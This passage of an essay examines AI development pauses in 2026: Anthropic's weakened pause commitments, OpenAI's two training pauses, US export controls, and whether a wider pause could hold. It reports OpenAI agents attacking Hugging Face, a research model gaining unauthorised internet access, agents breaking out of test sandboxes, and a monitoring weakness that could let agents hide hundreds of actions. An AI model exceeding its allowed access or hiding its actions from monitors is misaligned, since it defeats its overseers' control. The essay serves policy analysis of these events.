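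The second reason and the race argument are serious, but the other two could equally support keeping the promise, because the pause was meant for situations where a company cannot tell whether its model is dangerous or cannot protect it from theft. In Anthropic's favour, it says it considered keeping the promise's wording and defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

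Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that can greatly speed up research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It would then delay until its own safeguards were as good. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

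These promises apply mainly when Anthropic would lose little by waiting. They would probably have no effect in a close race with careless rivals, which is when the danger is greatest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it can change the policy with its board's approval. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between February and the end of May.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. The change came up again in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that the company warns about recursively self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and concludes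 that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) lists among the organisers' charges that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, lobbied to weaken safety bills, and presented self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

The statement's signatories also accuse Anthropic of having "quietly" weakened its pledges. The pledge did become weaker, but "quietly" is unfair as a description of February, when the company published the new policy with a long explanation. The signatories include Nate Soares and the founder of PauseAI, who want a halt, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Their agreement is evidence of how widely people distrust the company, but it is little evidence of how many would support a pause.

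Anthropic has since voluntarily held back some of its work, including the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

### OpenAI's two pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face and it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week stop to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while staff trained and tested models on a smaller scale.

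The company used the time to separate risky jobs from the internet and from one another, and to test its defences by attacking them. It also extended its monitoring, which had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, automated detectors check a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough AI investigators. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

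OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". However, its later restrictions on Astra had little effect on training overall, because researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models.

The second pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that training run and then decided to halt all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further.

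During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and training resumed on 1 October without access to the live internet, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the pause improved the security of other organisations' software too.

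On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It describes a full safety case, the kind of structured argument used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

Unlike most proposals for a halt, the September pause had a clear test for ending it. This was possible because OpenAI was repairing a particular fault. The test would not have shown that its models had safe aims, and OpenAI decided for itself that it had passed. Outside checks were limited. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, said that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected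 its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

There is no good evidence that rivals gained from either pause. No other leading company is known to have paused in response, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Even so, Astra was on sale by 3 September. Chinese models fell further behind the American frontier during the autumn. But the pauses lasted only 14 and 11 days, so a small gain for rivals could easily have gone unnoticed in such comparisons.

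### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how quickly a state can act against a single company. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day, 12 June (law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*), and access returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

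Anthropic complied fully, but the order concerned the use of finished models and did not stop the company from training others. The government also had not announced in advance any standard that the models failed to meet. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst kind of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. Its author suspected that the administration was continuing a feud over military uses of Claude. That is a guess about motives, but a company that shares this suspicion will have less reason to tell officials about a dangerous model.

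The administration further limited releases in late June, when OpenAI agreed under government pressure to offer GPT-5.6 first to a small group of customers whom officials had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory. The gap between American and Chinese models later widened, so the forecast has not come true yet, but two models were unavailable for only 19 days, which is too short to test it fully. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

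### Could a longer or wider pause hold?

OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop part of its most important work at short notice, use the time well and remain a leading company. A government can also take a model off the market in a day. Short pauses are therefore possible despite competition, contrary to the claim some people make that competition rules out any pause.

The risk of a longer pause depends on how far ahead the company is. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days. If a company with a three-month lead stops all frontier work for that long while its rivals keep going, it loses at most about a quarter of its lead. OpenAI lost less than it would have in a full stop because it paused only part of its work. It also had a commercial reason to pause, since another escape could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits. A company with a three-month lead that stops for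 a year will probably fall behind, though no AI company has yet stayed paused while a competitor overtook it.

A general pause would need rivals to stop as well, and none of the AI cases tested whether they would. The older test moratorium relied on trust between enemies and ended when one of them was ready to resume. The two agreements that lasted set limits that outsiders could check, and both left their members another way to get much of what they wanted. The Montreal Protocol also made it expensive to stay out. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty copies that last feature by denying chips to countries that refuse to join, and inspectors could check large data centres. But the treaty offers much less to a government that wants the most powerful AI for its own defence, beyond the assurance that its rivals will not have it either.
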